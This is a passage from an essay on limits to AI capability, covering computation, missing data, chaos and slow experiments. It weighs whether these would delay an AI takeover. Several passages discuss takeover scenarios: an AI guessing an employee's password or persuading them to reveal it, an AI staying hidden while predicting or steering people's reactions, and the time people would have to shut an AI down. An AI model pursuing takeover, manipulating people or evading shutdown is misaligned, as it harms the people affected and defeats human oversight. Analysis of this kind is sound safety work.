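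Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), works with the average density of electrons at each point instead of every combination of positions. In the example above, the density needs only 10³ numbers however many electrons there are. In principle the density is enough to give the exact energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so every practical version of DFT approximates that part.

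The band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a material can have, is a good test of methods for predicting a material's properties. Its size determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The simplest version of DFT, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud, and it often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW describes the interactions between electrons better, but it takes much longer to run.

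LDA's running time grows roughly as *N*³, where *N* is the number of electrons that matter for the calculation, and GW's grows roughly as *N*⁴. If a 128-core machine does an LDA calculation for 100 electrons in one minute, and the two methods differ only in this extra factor of *N*, a GW calculation for the same electrons on that machine would take 100 minutes.

| Electrons | LDA (*N*³) | GW (*N*⁴) |
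|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, but a calculation that takes 19,000 years is still intractable in practice. A thousand times as much computing would let GW handle only 5.6 times as many electrons. If an AI had a million such machines and could divide the work perfectly among them, it could in principle finish the 1,000-electron GW calculation in a minute, but the 10,000-electron one would still take a week.

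Even then the answer wouldn't be exact. When Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a thorough version of GW in 2006, its band gaps were off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No method at the time was guaranteed to predict the band gap of an arbitrary new material to within 1%.

Rough calculations are still useful because they help a designer decide which candidates deserve a closer look. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate materials with 100 electrons each. Running GW on all of them would take 1.9 years on the machine above. Running LDA on all of them takes a week, and running GW on the most promising tenth takes another ten weeks. The laboratory can then make the best few. This works only if LDA ranks the candidates in roughly the right order. LDA usually underestimates band gaps, and if it always did so by the same proportion, the ranking would be perfect.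 If the error varies from one material to another, the LDA step could eliminate the best candidate.

### Learned shortcuts and a quantum limit

Machine learning has recently changed this trade-off in two ways. The first is through neural networks trained to imitate DFT. In May 2025, Meta and its partners released a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. Networks trained on such data can estimate energies and forces about 10,000 times as fast as DFT. The computation they need also grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, because each atom's contribution depends mainly on its neighbours. This makes longer simulations of larger systems practical, but even a network that imitated DFT perfectly would reproduce its errors.

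The other way is to learn the part of the DFT formula that nobody knows. In 2025, Microsoft researchers did this with Skala, a network trained on slower, more accurate calculations. Its typical error for the energies that hold small molecules together was about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as accurate enough to replace many measurements. But an error of that size in a drug's binding energy changes its predicted binding strength about fivefold at room temperature. Accuracy on small molecules also doesn't guarantee accuracy on metals or whole proteins.

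Both methods still need data, but a computer can produce it without a laboratory. More computing therefore improves these predictions much more directly than it does predictions about living cells. Someone who could instantly run the most accurate method on any molecule could create a far better training set than anyone has now.

Theorists have proved that no shortcut of this kind can be exact in every case, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP. The assumption concerns QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, which contains problems where a quantum computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons is QMA-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in QMA, when the electrons can be subject to any pattern of magnetic fields. A fast way to compute the exact DFT formula would therefore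 make it possible to solve every problem in QMA quickly, which most researchers think even quantum computers can't do.

This too is a worst-case result. The proof uses fields that encode a computation. Ordinary molecules don't have such fields, and the usual approximations work well for the electrons in many of them. The difficult cases tend to involve strong interactions between many electrons, as in some metal compounds. Quantum computers might eventually help with these, but a designer who needs a binder rather than a particular metal compound can often choose a molecule that is easier to model.

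### From binding to a working medicine or device

Besides binding to its target, a medicine has to change what the target does and leave other proteins alone. NVIDIA tested its binders against all 127 targets, including ones they weren't meant for, and every target was bound by at least one binder designed for something else. Some of NVIDIA's other designs blocked a signal that limits muscle growth, which is evidence of a useful effect, but only in cells in a dish.

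A medicine must also dissolve, survive storage and avoid provoking the immune system. Latent Labs tested its antibodies for several such properties, and 47% of those that bound were as good as existing medicines on all four main measures. Of 24 designs for one target, TNFL9, five bound, the team studied four of those further, and two met every criterion.

None of the four caused a detectable immune reaction in blood cells from ten healthy donors. This is encouraging, but ten people are too few to rule out a common problem. If one person in ten would react, there is a 35% chance that none of ten donors would. The company notes that animal and clinical tests are still to come.

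The designer also has to know which protein to target. Jones points out that researchers know protein fibres build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but not how misfolded proteins do the damage. Most drugs aimed at the fibres have failed, and the few that regulators have approved slow the decline only modestly. A program that could design a perfect binder for any protein still wouldn't identify which protein to target, and nobody has a whole-cell model good enough to do that.

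Yudkowsky accepts part of this point. He has written that AlphaFold didn't solve the problem of designing a protein that performs a specified chemical function in a living environment. He is confident that a superintelligence could solve it because of the progress AI has already made. But that progress has been fastest on problems where a laboratory can check a result in days, such as binding. Chai-2's computing took only about a day, so making it instant would hardly shorten a two-week round. Better predictions would help more if they made some of the rounds unnecessary.

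A material with the right predicted properties can also fail in a product. The usual band-gap calculation describes a perfect crystal, whereas a real one contains impurities and missing atoms that depend on how the factory made it. A solar panel also needs electrical contacts that don't react with the crystal, and a seal that keeps out damp for 25 years. Even a very precise band-gap calculation doesn't show whether the material will break down in damp weather.

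## Missing data: what more reasoning cannot supply

Data scarcity limits a manufacturer who wants to know whether a solar panel survives damp weather. The manufacturer can find out by leaving some panels in damp air and waiting. Until somebody does that, the answer isn't in any book or database, and a cleverer engineer can only make a better guess.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) points out that this intelligence would need a correct model of how the world works, data about the world's present state, and enough computing power to work out what follows. Laplace knew that nobody would ever have all three, and used the example to explain why people need probability.

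A critic of takeover scenarios gives an example that helps distinguish missing data from other limits. An AI chats with an employee for a week and then has to guess the employee's password. If the password has ten characters, all lower-case letters or digits, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. If the AI also has a file that the password unlocks, it can test its own guesses, and at a billion a second it would finish in about 42 days at most. The limit is then computation, because the answer follows from what the AI already has. If a courier is due to deliver the password next Tuesday, the AI has to wait, and the limit is latency. But if the AI has only the chat, and the employee picked the characters at random, the limit is missing data, because neither more computing nor more waiting would reveal the password.

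Data can be missing because nobody has made the measurements, because the facts concern one particular system or person, or because nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. These gaps need different remedies.

### How cells respond to a changed gene

Protein designers could learn from a large archive of measured structures, but there is much less data on how a living cell will react to a change. In a common experiment, biologists turn one gene up or down in each of many cells, then count the cells' RNA molecules to see how active the other genes have become. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make 200 million pairs. At 1,000 cells per pair, testing every pair in one cell type would take 200 billion cells.

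Researchers have therefore trained models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven of these models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The models learned from 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs of changes in a line of leukaemia cells, then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a rule that multiplies the separate effects of the two changes. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that doing both will raise it sixfold.

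All seven models did worse than the rule. The rule fails when two changes together have a surprising effect, and the data contained 5,035 such cases. But the models were no better at finding these cases than a method that always predicts no change.

More data of the right kind did help. For genes that the models had never seen changed, the most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell. Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little, probably because they show which genes are active together but not which genes control others.

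Two public contests gave similar results. In 2025, more than 300 teams made final predictions about human embryonic stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models didn't consistently beat naive baselines, and that almost all did worse than the baseline when scored by average error. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a harder task, in which teams saw only undisturbed cells of each type and had to predict the effects of turning down particular genes.

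The leading teams began with measured responses from other cells and adjusted them, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 already had published results in the leukaemia line, and 298 had results in two other lines. Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, won with a score of 0.44. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using public data from 128 studies. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large set of new measurements.

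Even the best models missed much of how cell types differ. When a gene was turned down in two cell types, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the top models' predictions had 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. Turning down one gene typically caused a clear change in 22 to 44 others, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500.

Experts disagree about how bad the models are. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open, because some newer ways of scoring favour the models. Scores can make a model look better or worse than it is. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) found that many tests copy one predicted result many times to stand for many cells. With 100 copies, a tiny predicted effect looks 7.6 times as statistically strong as it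 should. In the paper's comparison of eight methods, a fairly simple one that used a catalogue of what each gene is known to do performed best.

Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, and none worked consistently on new cell types. They list the measurements that would help, such as readings at several times after a change, counts of proteins as well as RNA, and experiments in whole tissue. One gap is harder to fill because counting a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after a change.

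Instant experiments would supply most of the missing data for cells that grow well in a dish, so the underlying limit is partly that experiments are slow. This doesn't apply to all cells. Arc Institute notes that some are rare, some won't multiply outside the body, and some diseased cells change when researchers try to grow them.

### One block of silicon, one person's cat

Physicists have measured silicon more thoroughly than almost any other material, but those measurements aren't enough to predict how a particular block will behave. Someone who could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly would still need to know whether the block is a single crystal, what its temperature is, and which impurities it contains. For example, one phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity more than a million times better.

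A laboratory could test the block within a day, so this kind of missing data is often quick to get. The difficulty is access, because somebody has to have the block to test it, just as an intruder has to get inside a private network to learn its layout.

Facts about people can be even less predictable. Suppose the AI finds a note saying that the employee's password is the name of their first cat. The family adopted the cat from a stranger, who had already named it. The AI might learn the employee's age, native language and education from a week of conversation, but these facts would be little help in predicting what a stranger named a cat 20 years ago. If the most popular name belongs to 2% of cats, the AI's best first guess has about a 2% chance of being right. Greater intelligence might help the AI estimate that 2% more accurately or persuade the employee to reveal the name, but it wouldn't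 make the guess more likely to be right.

### Starting conditions and chaos

Sometimes people can measure the right thing but never precisely enough. In a chaotic system, an error of size δ in the starting measurement grows to about δ × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the error's growth rate. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, it stays useful for a time

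*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Making δ a thousand times smaller adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Making it another thousand times smaller adds the same amount again, although the measurements are then a million times as precise as at first.

The practical effect depends on λ. The table uses published estimates of 1/λ, the time an error takes to grow about 2.7 times.

| System | 1/λ | Gain from measuring 1,000 times more precisely |
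|---|---|---|
| A small double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) | 0.13 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Large-scale weather | about 2.2 days | about 15 days |
| The orbits of the inner planets | about 5 million years | about 35 million years |

Chaos therefore doesn't prevent planning a trip to Mars. The weather figure comes from a 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, which estimated that making the initial measurements ten times as precise would extend useful forecasts from about ten days to up to 15. The 15 days in the table are probably too optimistic, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. Removing the large errors would leave the small, fast-growing ones.

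Better methods can still improve forecasts made from the same observations. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that GenCast, an AI trained on 40 years of past weather, beat the leading physics-based system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that physics-based system, has also issued AI forecasts since February 2025, and says they are up to 20% better on some measures. With the λ in the table, a 20% smaller error gives about half a day of extra warning. That helps someone prepare for a storm, but it doesn't let anyone plan around next month's weather.

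A 2025 result suggests that starting conditions matter more than the method in weather forecasting. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an existing AI weather model until its forecasts matched what had happened. The errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Forecasters couldn't do this in real time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, its errors fell by only 21% at best, so many of the adjustments must have compensated for faults in the first model. Detailed forecasts may be able to reach further than the usual estimate of about two weeks, but that would still take much better measurements.

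### Events too rare to learn from

A system can collect an enormous amount of data and still have almost none about the situation it meets next. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with no one at the wheel. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, by Waymo's analysis, they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California banned the cars from its freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

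A calculation shows why 270 million miles may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange road situation, and each occurs on average once in a billion miles. A fleet would then meet a strange situation about once every million miles, or about 270 times in all. Some would be repeats, so the fleet would have met only about 237 of the 1,000 kinds, and the next strange situation would have a 76% chance of being a new kind. After ten times as many miles, that chance would still be 7%.

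Waymo's trouble wasn't only a lack of data, though. Construction closures are common, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly entered work zones and that the company had already paused freeway rides once that year. Waymo may have had too few examples of the right kind, since Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that only five of its 13 service areas had freeway rides. But a person who has never seen a particular closure usually understands what the cones are for, and a car that understood this equally well might not have needed more driving data.

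Waymo can rehearse unusual situations in simulation, but only those that its engineers anticipate or its software generates. An AI planning a takeover would face this problem more severely, because it would have no past AI takeovers from which to learn how people would respond.

### Can a better reasoner manage with less?

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made a bold claim about learning from little data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

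At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are around one part in a billion, so the two theories' predictions would differ by roughly a tenth of the width of an atom, while a pixel covers perhaps a millimetre. The reasoner could think of both theories, but it couldn't use the video to choose between them.

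Better reasoning has sometimes got a great deal out of old data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune within one degree of that position. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet near the Sun, but that planet didn't exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity with general relativity, without needing new measurements of Mercury. So the old data contained more than Le Verrier had found in them, but a very capable reasoner could still draw a wrong conclusion from them that only further observation could rule out.

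Research on cells also gives this reply some support. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that recovered 49% of the achievable signal on one measure, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. The team then used the model to choose drug-like compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to kill, and some of them worked in the laboratory. Earlier models had clearly left useful information in the existing data unused.

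But CellGemma also learned from more than 564 million cell measurements, so its success isn't a clear example of doing more with less data. Models also do worse when they have to predict beyond what researchers have measured. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that one model's accuracy fell steadily as a cell's true response became less like any response in the training data. The paper attributes this to the model's design, so a better design might stay accurate on less familiar responses.

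The reply is therefore strongest when the existing data contain unused clues, as they did for Neptune and probably still do for cells. It fails for the random password because the chat contains no clues to it. In cases between these, a better reasoner can choose more informative measurements and so need fewer of them.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Another reply is that an AI wouldn't have to predict a system to control it. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't say where it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and moving. If left alone, a broom 1.3 metres long doubles its lean about every fifth of a second, so one that starts with a lean of a tenth of a degree falls to the floor within about two seconds. If the person brings the lean back to a tenth of a degree every fifth of a second, it never exceeds two tenths.

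Chaos can even reduce the force needed to control a system, because a small push grows into a large change. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to redirect the ISEE-3 satellite towards a comet, which it reached in 1985. It didn't have nearly enough fuel to go there directly.

An AI may not need detailed predictions if it can measure the system often, act quickly and recover from mistakes. A factory manager with spare parts doesn't have to predict which truck will break down, and a doctor can adjust a patient's insulin from regular blood tests without predicting every meal. An AI might do the same with people by watching how they react and changing its approach.

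Control is much harder when the pushes are weak or slow. In principle, a small change to the air today could move a storm two weeks from now, but choosing the right change would require an accurate two-week forecast. By contrast, ISEE-3's engineers could calculate the effect of each burn because space is nearly empty and the orbits of the Earth and Moon are known very precisely.

Control also fails if the first mistake is final. Someone learning to balance a broom can drop it a hundred times, but an AI that had to stay hidden would need to predict people's reactions well enough on its first attempt.

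## Slow experiments: what sets the wait and how far it can be cut

Someone who can afford to fail can learn by trial and error, even about something nobody can predict. The cost is mostly time. A dropped broom wastes a few seconds, but a drug that fails in patients can waste years. When rounds of designing and testing have to follow one another,

total time = rounds × (design time + test latency).

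Suppose a company is developing a waterproof glue. Each round takes two weeks to design and six weeks to test, and the company needs five rounds, so the project takes 40 weeks. The table shows how much time faster or better thinking would save.

| | Rounds | Design time | Test latency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 5 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Instant design | 5 | 0 | 6 weeks | 30 weeks |
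| Instant design and better predictions | 2 | 0 | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Instant design, right first time | 1 | 0 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Thinking faster saves only a quarter of the time, but thinking better can save much more by eliminating whole rounds, each with a six-week test. Even a designer that was always right would probably run one test, since nobody could be sure beforehand that the glue would hold.

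### Tests that can run side by side

More equipment can also reduce the number of rounds an experiment needs. Suppose an oven has 1,000 settings and a baker wants the lowest one that cooks a loaf through. Each trial loaf shows only whether its setting was high enough. With one oven, the baker can halve the remaining range each round by testing the middle setting, and finish in ten rounds. With nine ovens, each round narrows the range to a tenth, so three rounds are enough. Finishing in one round would take 999 ovens, 111 times as many as finishing in three.

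This works because the baker can list all the options at the start. A test has to wait if it needs an earlier test's result or something that test produced. For example, a biologist can't study a mouse's grandchildren until they are born. Amodei notes that some discoveries need tools that come from earlier ones. But he thinks most major discoveries in biology are independent, so researchers could work on many at once.

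Engineers can often test the parts of a device separately. Suppose ten new parts each have a 90% chance of working. The chance that all ten work the first time is only 35%. But if an engineer tests them side by side and redesigns the ones that fail, with the same odds each time, the chance of having ten working parts rises to 90% after two rounds and 99% after three. Parts that work alone can still fail together. A motor's heat might warp its plastic case, for example, and the engineer may not find out until testing the whole device.

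Extra equipment doesn't shorten an individual test. A manufacturer that leaves a thousand solar panels in damp air for a day learns very little about how a panel will hold up over ten years.

### How long a test takes

According to Amodei, experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and human experiments often take years. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* gives three to six weeks for making a new protein and measuring how well it binds, but the team behind Chai-2 designed and tested its antibodies in less than two weeks.

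Some of this waiting is for cells to divide. A human cell that divides once a day takes 20 days to become about a million cells, because that requires 20 doublings. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes need less than seven hours. A researcher who can use bacteria instead of human cells gets an answer much sooner, but the answer may not be true of human cells.

Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing. The standard damp-heat test for solar panels keeps them at 85 °C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions go twice as fast for every extra 10 °C. If that held for the panel, the test would be equivalent to about seven years at 25 °C. At 105 °C, the same test would be equivalent to 29 years, longer than most panels have to last. But the plastic layers might then break down in ways that never happen on a roof, so the test wouldn't show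 the manufacturer how the panels fail in normal use.

The length of a medical trial depends partly on how well the treatment works. To detect an effect half as large, researchers need about four times as many patients, who take longer to recruit. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. When a treatment works very well, approval can be much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have taken about two.

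Even a very effective drug can take a long time to test if the disease progresses slowly. Ageing takes decades, so researchers would want a biomarker, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. Using one could save years, but a drug might improve the biomarker without helping the patient.

Refitting a factory takes from weeks to many months. Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927 and didn't start selling its successor until December, because the new car needed different machines. In spring 2020 General Motors took only about a month to start making hospital ventilators in a car-parts plant, but it used another company's finished design. Even a factory already set up for advanced chips needs about five months to make and package a batch.

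### One medicine from design to its latest trial

Rentosertib is probably the best test so far of how much time AI can save in developing a medicine. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the damage but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

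| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About mid-2019 | Insilico starts looking for a target |
| February 2021 | It chooses a molecule to develop |
| November 2021 | The first healthy volunteer takes a tiny dose |
| June 2023 | The first patients join a Phase IIa trial |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results |
| July 2026 | Insilico announces a Phase III trial |

The Phase IIa trial gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), patients on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is promising, but each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients. The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

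If Insilico recruits those patients within a year, it should have results in the second half of 2028, about nine years after the project began. Choosing the target and designing the molecule took about 18 months, so doing both instantly would have saved only a sixth of the total. Insilico says it now reaches this stage in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project. AI has already removed much of the delay in design, and most of the remaining delay comes after the design stage.

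Only part of that remaining time is biologically necessary. A patient spends 12 weeks in the first of these trials and 52 in the second, a total of less than 15 months. Much of the rest goes on recruiting patients, making the drug, analysing results, raising money and getting permission. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico also decided to skip a Phase IIb trial in China and go straight to Phase III. However, measuring how patients do after a year on the drug still takes at least a year.

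### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots can shorten the wait between experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply using material extracted from cells instead of living cells. In each round GPT-5 chose a large batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch.

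After six rounds in six months, a gram of the test protein cost $422, compared with $698 for the best published method. The paper reports about 30,000 different mixtures, while OpenAI gives a total of more than 36,000. No human team would test that many by hand. The savings weren't all due to GPT-5, however. After the third round, people improved two of the main ingredients. They also gave the model internet access and the paper describing the previous record. People still prepared and loaded the supplies.

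The robots normally left each mixture to react for 20 hours. Six waits add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. Batches had to share the machines, people had to buy ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and the team had to fix problems such as chemicals that wouldn't stay dissolved. A laboratory with more machines and fewer problems could probably have done the same six rounds in weeks.

Choosing something quick to test can help even more than automation. *Aptamers as a sandbox* tested aptamers, which need three laboratory steps per round, compared with seven for proteins, so each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per design. Three rounds took roughly a month, whereas three rounds of protein tests at three to six weeks each would have taken two to four months.

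The aptamer researchers also checked whether a computer could have replaced the laboratory, using 12 computed scores to predict which of the third-round designs for myoglobin would work. Ten of the scores picked a working design over a failed one only 36% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two were right 73% and 76% of the time, but they measured only how stably the DNA folds, regardless of the target. The experiments were therefore necessary for this kind of molecule.

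Most laboratories were built for people, and robots are only starting to be able to work in them. *BioAgent* (2026) tested a robot 50 times on each of a range of skills. The robot succeeded 100% of the time at picking up a culture plate, 94% at taking one out of an incubator and 84% at tightening the cap on a tube. The best of three earlier methods succeeded 66%, 68% and 52% of the time on the same skills.

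A robot that succeeds in 50 out of 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. If each step of a 20-step procedure failed at that rate, the whole procedure would succeed only 29% of the time unless the robot could notice and correct its mistakes. Robots will need to be much more reliable before they can run a month-long experiment unattended.

They also depend less and less on people to teach them. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an AI agent that works out which skills its robot lacks for a task, such as sealing a plate, and develops them in simulation and on the real robot. *JARVIS* (November 2026) describes an agent that designs circuit boards, builds them on unmodified machines, tests them without human help, and uses the results to design the next one. Circuit boards suit this approach because instruments can measure them as soon as they are finished.

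Automated laboratories can also misjudge their results. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the team published a correction in January 2026, revising its claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. The review therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a laboratory can work together, but does not treat 41 as a reliable count of new materials.

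*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The survey may overrepresent heavy AI users. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

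### Whether AI can replace laboratory training

Until robots can do most laboratory work, an AI will need people to do it. If it could guide complete beginners through an experiment, it would have far more people to choose from. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time.

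AI made little difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four.

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the beginners with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew human cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average beginner's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

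Poor planning seems to be part of the reason AI did not help novices more in the lab, along with the need for practical skills that nobody can learn from a chatbot. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records for one task and found that many participants had failed at the planning stage, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The AI models had often given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

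AI already helps beginners much more with tasks that need no laboratory than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. These results don't show how much AI would help trained technicians, whom an AI with enough money could hire.

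### Would slow experiments delay a takeover?

Many people think so. Their argument has four premises:

1. Taking over would require physical technology that doesn't exist yet.
2. Even a superintelligence couldn't get that technology right using existing knowledge alone.
3. Simulation can't replace the missing tests, and nobody can hurry them much.
4. The delay would give people time to notice and stop the AI.

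The critic who gave the employee password example says that having to experiment would hurt an AI's chances in three ways. The plan would take longer, because someone has to set up each experiment, run it and work out what went wrong. The AI would make mistakes because it would be relying on approximations, and some of them might be irreversible. Each experiment would also give people a chance to discover the plan.

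*Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The post argues that really new technology takes decades. By its count, the Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and another 23 years passed before anyone mass-produced one. LED lighting took at least 30 years to become commercially useful. The post accepts that engineers can work very quickly when they build on earlier technology, as Lockheed did when it designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War.

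These examples are weaker than they look. Factories built tens of thousands of aeroplanes during the First World War, so the 23 years is about twice the real figure. More importantly, the dates don't show how many rounds of testing the work required or how long each one took. One commenter pointed out that some inventions waited for decades because few people were working on them or because the right materials didn't exist yet. An AI with plenty of researchers would avoid the first delay and would start with today's materials.

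The post also quotes a commenter called anonymousaisafety, who argues that no factory is so automated that an AI could take it over and immediately make something else. Workers have to bring in raw materials, move half-finished products between machines and adjust the machines for each new product. An AI that wanted a fully automatic factory would have to build it using existing factories. This is a good reason to expect some delay, but General Motors' experience with ventilators suggests that the delay could be months rather than decades for a product that somebody has already designed.

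#### Fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do. NASA's 2012 landing of the Curiosity rover on Mars gives this some support. A hovering platform lowered the rover on cables, and it worked the first time, although nobody could rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where the gravity is stronger and the air is much thicker. However, NASA had spent years testing the parts, and scientists understand the physics of falling objects much better than the biology of cells. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, even though their developers tested them in cells and animals first.

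Another commenter on *Contra EY* suggested that an AI could avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict and build what it needs from a larger number of simple ones. Protein designers already do something similar when they discard designs whose computer predictions have low confidence. The approach works if at least one way to do the job is predictable, but if the only workable material is one that nobody understands, someone will have to test it.

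#### Faster experiments

Robots could shorten the wait for many tests. A reader of Amodei's essay expected humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. This is plausible for work like the GPT-5 project, where the mixtures were reacting for only a small part of the six months. It's much less plausible for rentosertib's latest trial, in which each patient has to take the drug for a year.

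Amodei's own forecast falls between the extremes. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which a smarter researcher might have thought of much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system it uses, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

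Amodei is open to the idea of getting 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about getting 100 years of progress in one. Although both would mean progress at least a hundred times as fast as now, a single year leaves less time for experiments that have to follow one another. With enough laboratories, an AI could run any number of ten-year projects side by side, but it couldn't fit ten one-year experiments into one year if each depended on the last.

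If the 30 years in *Contra EY* were right for a human effort and AI sped it up tenfold, the delay would be three years. This is only a rough guess, because Amodei's tenfold figure was for biology, not factories. Three years would be a long wait for an AI that people were trying to shut down, but not for one they saw no reason to shut down.

#### Plans that need no new technology

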